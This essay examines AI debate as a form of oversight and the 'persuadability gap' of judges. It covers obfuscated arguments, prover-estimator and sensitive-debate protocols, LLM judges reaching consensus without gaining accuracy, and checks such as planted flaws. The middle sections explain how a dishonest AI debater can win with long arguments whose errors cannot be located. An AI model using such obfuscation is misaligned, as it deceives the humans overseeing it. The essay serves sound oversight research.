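Two equally convincing cases can leave a judge's original view unchanged. Even an ideal judge should keep that view if the arguments on each side are equally strong evidence, so her verdict will be no more accurate than her original view.

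In Carro and colleagues' experiment on unfamiliar science, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much like the stubborn judge with mostly wrong beliefs when they instructed it to hold a false belief. Debate removed the gap but left the model less accurate than a lone advocate had. On a moral question, an experimenter would have seen the gap disappear but not the fall in accuracy.

### True cases that are too long to defend

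An honest debater can also lose because its opponent's false argument is too complicated to refute. Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) called this the obfuscated arguments problem. In their tests with human debaters and judges, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with fatal errors in only a few steps. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are wrong. The honest debater can only say that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

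Barnes and Christiano illustrated the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that mathematicians know to be a product of smaller numbers, though nobody has published them. The dishonest debater picks a value X and claims that the number has no factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could reliably identify the false one could also factor the number. Barnes and Christiano didn't think this trick would defeat debate, because a judge might understand that finding factors is much harder than testing whether any exist. But they thought they could construct less obvious versions for all the physics questions they had been studying.

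The same problem can make a true case lose. Its argument may be long and correct throughout, but a dishonest opponent can claim there must be an error somewhere. To the judge, this claim looks almost the same as an honest debater's complaint about a false argument. When Barnes and Christiano began to write out honest arguments for two questions, each argument had about 30 steps and was still less than half finished. If a judge were independently 99% sure of each step in a 60-step argument, she would be only 55% sure that all the steps were correct.

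A judge is easy to exploit if she believes every long argument that nobody refutes. If she distrusts them all, her gap may be small, but she has to guess or rely on what she already believed.

Policy questions seem especially prone to this. Barnes and Christiano point out that experts are justified in being 90% confident much more often than they can write down an argument for it that a layperson can check. A diplomat with thirty years' experience may be right to expect the agreement to hold but unable to break that judgment into steps our official can verify.

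### What the theoretical replies solve

One response is to have the first AI write out every step of its reasoning. The second AI points to a step it thinks is wrong, and a person checks only that step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an essay on the mathematics of debate, explains that an honest AI can win this game with little more computation than it takes to solve the problem. However, a person must be able to judge every step. If an AI reached its answer by shortcuts that people don't understand, the version written for people could be far too long to produce. According to the essay, the AIs could instead divide the problem into parts and examine only some of them, but this brings back obfuscated arguments.

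*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the opponent's job so that it doesn't have to find the error. One AI, the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each smaller claim is true, and the prover picks one to examine further. The prover gets a larger reward the further the estimator's probability is from the truth, if it correctly predicts whether that probability is too high or too low.

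Suppose one of ten smaller claims is false and neither AI knows which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true one, where the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points, so it gains very little from obfuscation.

A true argument is guaranteed to win this game only if it is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts can't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ × ε, where a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that a majority do so has a ρ of 4, because a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it. A faulty definition of stability caused an error in the paper's original main theorem, which the July 2026 version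 corrects.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* achieves stronger guarantees for the same class of problems. The opponent either shows that an argument is too fragile or picks one of its smaller claims to examine. Suppose an AI falsely claims that a majority of papers support it. If it says that two thirds do, an opponent that checks one of those papers at random has at least a one in four chance of finding a false claim. If it says that only 50 out of 99 do, the opponent may have to check all 50. Brown-Cohen and colleagues could guarantee honest answers only on average, but under these rules honesty is each AI's best strategy whatever the other does. The paper also proves that no other rules can be substantially more efficient without further assumptions about how human judgment works.

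A fragile argument can therefore lose even if it is true. The case for signing may depend on five conditions, including that inspectors can detect violations and that better algorithms won't make the cap obsolete. If the case fails when any one of them fails, ρ is 5, and the opponent can do no better than checking all five. Both papers argue that people should distrust fragile arguments when the judgments supporting them are imprecise. That is sensible, but some good policies depend on several things going right.

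Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe rejecting an unstable argument as erring on the side of safety. Our official has no such safe option, because rejecting the case for signing means refusing to sign. If the cases for signing and refusing are both unstable, she is left with her original opinion.

### Judges who agree without being right

Judges can also come to agree more without becoming much more accurate. Shu had seven AI judges decide whether computer programs were correct, first independently and then in three rounds in which they saw each other's verdicts and short extracts of their reasoning. After one round, the share of unanimous decisions rose from 39.5% to 95.2%, while the majority's accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%. Before the discussion, the majority was wrong about 24 programs, and at least one judge dissented on 16 of them. After the third round, the majority was wrong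 about 22 programs, and no judge dissented on any of them.

Little of this seems to have come from persuasion. When Shu asked the judges to reconsider without showing them anyone else's opinion, unanimity rose about 80% as much as it did after a full round of discussion. When the judges saw the others' verdicts but not their reasoning, it rose about 92% as much. These figures cover only the programs on which every judge gave a usable answer, which tended to be the easier ones.

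Shu's models were judges conferring with each other, so the experiment didn't measure a persuadability gap, but conferring could hide such a gap. Suppose seven officials each believe whichever advocate they hear. Four hear the case for signing and three hear the case for refusing, so the gap is 100 points. If they then confer and the minority gives way, all seven sign and the measured gap falls to zero. But if one of the four had heard the case for refusing, all seven would have refused. Experimenters should collect verdicts before judges talk to each other.

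### Does a steady judge notice what matters?

A judge that ignores irrelevant changes may also ignore relevant ones. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured invariance and sensitivity in seven AI judges. Invariance is the probability that a judge keeps its verdict after an edit that doesn't affect the correct verdict, such as reordering clauses. Sensitivity is the probability that it changes its verdict after an edit that does.

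The judges assessed whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. One kind of edit widened a claim, for example from one group to a larger one, and another made it more confident. Three people, who didn't know which version had been edited, decided whether each edit made the claim go too far. The threshold for changing a verdict had to leave verdicts unchanged after at least 90% of the harmless edits. At that threshold, the judges kept their verdicts after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed them after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered.

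Chen and colleagues also offer a proof that invariance and sensitivity do not limit each other. For any two probabilities, they construct a judge that keeps its verdict after harmless edits with the first probability (its invariance) and changes it after relevant edits with the second (its sensitivity). The construction works if every edit produces a different text, because the judge's answers can then vary independently.

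The proposition can fail if different edits lead to the same text. Suppose a harmless edit turns text 1 into text 2, and relevant edits turn both into text 3. If only two verdicts are possible, a judge that always responds to relevant edits must give texts 1 and 2 the same verdict, because both must differ from its verdict on text 3. The judge is then automatically invariant to the harmless edit. The proposition needs a condition that rules out these overlaps, which is easy to meet in practice. The proof shows only that such judges are possible, and the measured figures are better evidence that insensitive judges are common.

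A judge that always gives the same verdict has perfect invariance and no sensitivity, much like the stubborn judges in the table. But a small gap differs from high invariance in two ways. Changing the advocate's side resembles a harmless edit because it doesn't affect whether the agreement is a good idea. But it does change the arguments the official hears, and on a single question she may have good reason to respond to them. Invariance also counts every changed verdict, whereas opposite changes cancel out in the gap, so the coin-flipper has no gap but an invariance of only 50%.

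Sensitivity is harder to measure without an answer key, because Chen and colleagues define a relevant edit by its effect on the correct verdict. But people who disagree about whether to sign the agreement can still agree that some changes make signing less attractive. If the agreement no longer lets inspectors enter data centres, for example, an official's confidence in it should fall. An experimenter could ask people with opposing views to confirm which way such a change should move the judge, then check whether the judge moves that way.

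### Checks to run alongside the gap

The table shows which of the inaccurate judges with no gap each check would rule out. The discerning judge should pass all of them.

| Check | Judges it rules out | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | The coin-flipper and both stubborn judges | Doesn't reveal what both debaters left out |
| Unannounced questions with an answer key | The coin-flipper and both stubborn judges, on those questions | Accuracy may not carry over to moral or policy questions |
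| Forecasts that later resolve | The coin-flipper and the stubborn judge with mostly wrong beliefs | Slow, and doesn't test values |
| Agreement with informed experts | The coin-flipper and the stubborn judge with mostly wrong beliefs | Experts may share the judge's errors |
| Unaided and neutral-briefing arms | Both stubborn judges | A change of verdict may be for the worse |

To plant a flaw, the experimenter inserts an error into one side's case, such as a conclusion that doesn't follow, and compares the result with the intact version. Credences are more useful than verdicts here, since a flaw may justify less confidence without justifying a different decision. The experimenter should also make harmless edits of similar length, because otherwise a judge that reacts to every change would seem to be detecting flaws. Chen and colleagues' judges changed their verdicts after 45% of edits that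 strengthened a word such as "some", but after only 21% of edits that removed a hedge such as "may", so the flaws should include overconfidence. In a debate, this check also tests whether the opponent notices the flaw.

Questions with an answer key can show the advocate's success rate on each side, and so which row of the table a judge belongs to. For our official, these might be about obscure arms-control agreements whose outcomes historians know. She shouldn't be able to tell which questions have a key, or she may take more care over them. With 100 such questions, an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about 9 points. That is small enough to distinguish the stubborn judge with mostly right beliefs from the coin-flipper and the discerning judge, but not clearly from the moved but informed one.

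A good score on these questions is less impressive if the right answers are easy to spot. Chen and colleagues found that simple models using only surface features such as length could reproduce 55% to 67% of the labels in five public test sets. Experimenters should check how well such a model does on the questions they use. Even a fair test can't rule out that an official has sound beliefs about past treaties but unsound ones about China.

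Forecasts bring the test closer to the real question. After the debate, the official could estimate the chance that inspectors will report a violation within a year of signing. If she signs, her forecast can be scored against what happens, and over many such decisions guesswork and mostly wrong beliefs will both score badly. But nobody will find out what would have happened if she had refused, and a perfect forecaster could still weigh the consequences badly.

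Experts can give an answer sooner. The experimenter could have them spend several weeks on the question with access to everything the debaters know, then compare the judges' verdicts with the majority expert view where there is one. On questions about values, the deliberating citizens used in DeliberationBench may be a better standard. If the judges disagree with the experts, asking the experts for their reasons may reveal something neither debater mentioned, or a sound reason that was too complicated to defend. If the judges agree with the experts, that may only be because they started with the same opinions.

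Unaided judgments help separate those possibilities. If officials reach the same verdict on every question with and without a debate, they may be stubborn, or they may have been right from the start. A change in their verdicts is more informative, as long as it is larger than the change from simply asking them twice. Shu's judges changed their verdicts about as often after reconsidering alone as after seeing other opinions, so the experiment needs a group that reconsiders without hearing any arguments. The neutral briefing then shows whether the debate moved officials in the same direction as the facts alone would have.

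### Why measure the gap at all?

Even an experimenter who needs all these checks has a reason to measure the gap, because it takes less time and work than most of them. It requires only a question, two sets of arguments and a modest number of judges. For the checks, someone has to write and test the questions with answer keys, experts have to spend weeks on the problem, and some forecasts take years to resolve.

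Measuring the gap also doesn't require a standard that people dispute. Officials who disagree about the agreement will probably disagree about which experts to trust, and possibly about which facts belong in a neutral briefing. They can still agree that the decision shouldn't depend on which instruction somebody gave the AI.

A large gap can also reveal a failure that everyone would otherwise miss, because it limits how accurate the judge can be even when nobody knows the right answer. That is a good reason to look for a better form of oversight, but not to accept an alternative just because its gap is smaller. The moved but informed judge has a 38-point gap, and it would be a mistake to replace her with a coin-flipper to shrink the gap.

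For the same reason, developers shouldn't train judges to minimise the gap. A judge can reach zero most easily by ignoring the advocate, so this training could produce stubborn judges. When the gap is already small, planted flaws are a good next test, because they also require fairly few resources, need no answer key for the main question, and can rule out the three inaccurate judges in the table that have a zero gap.
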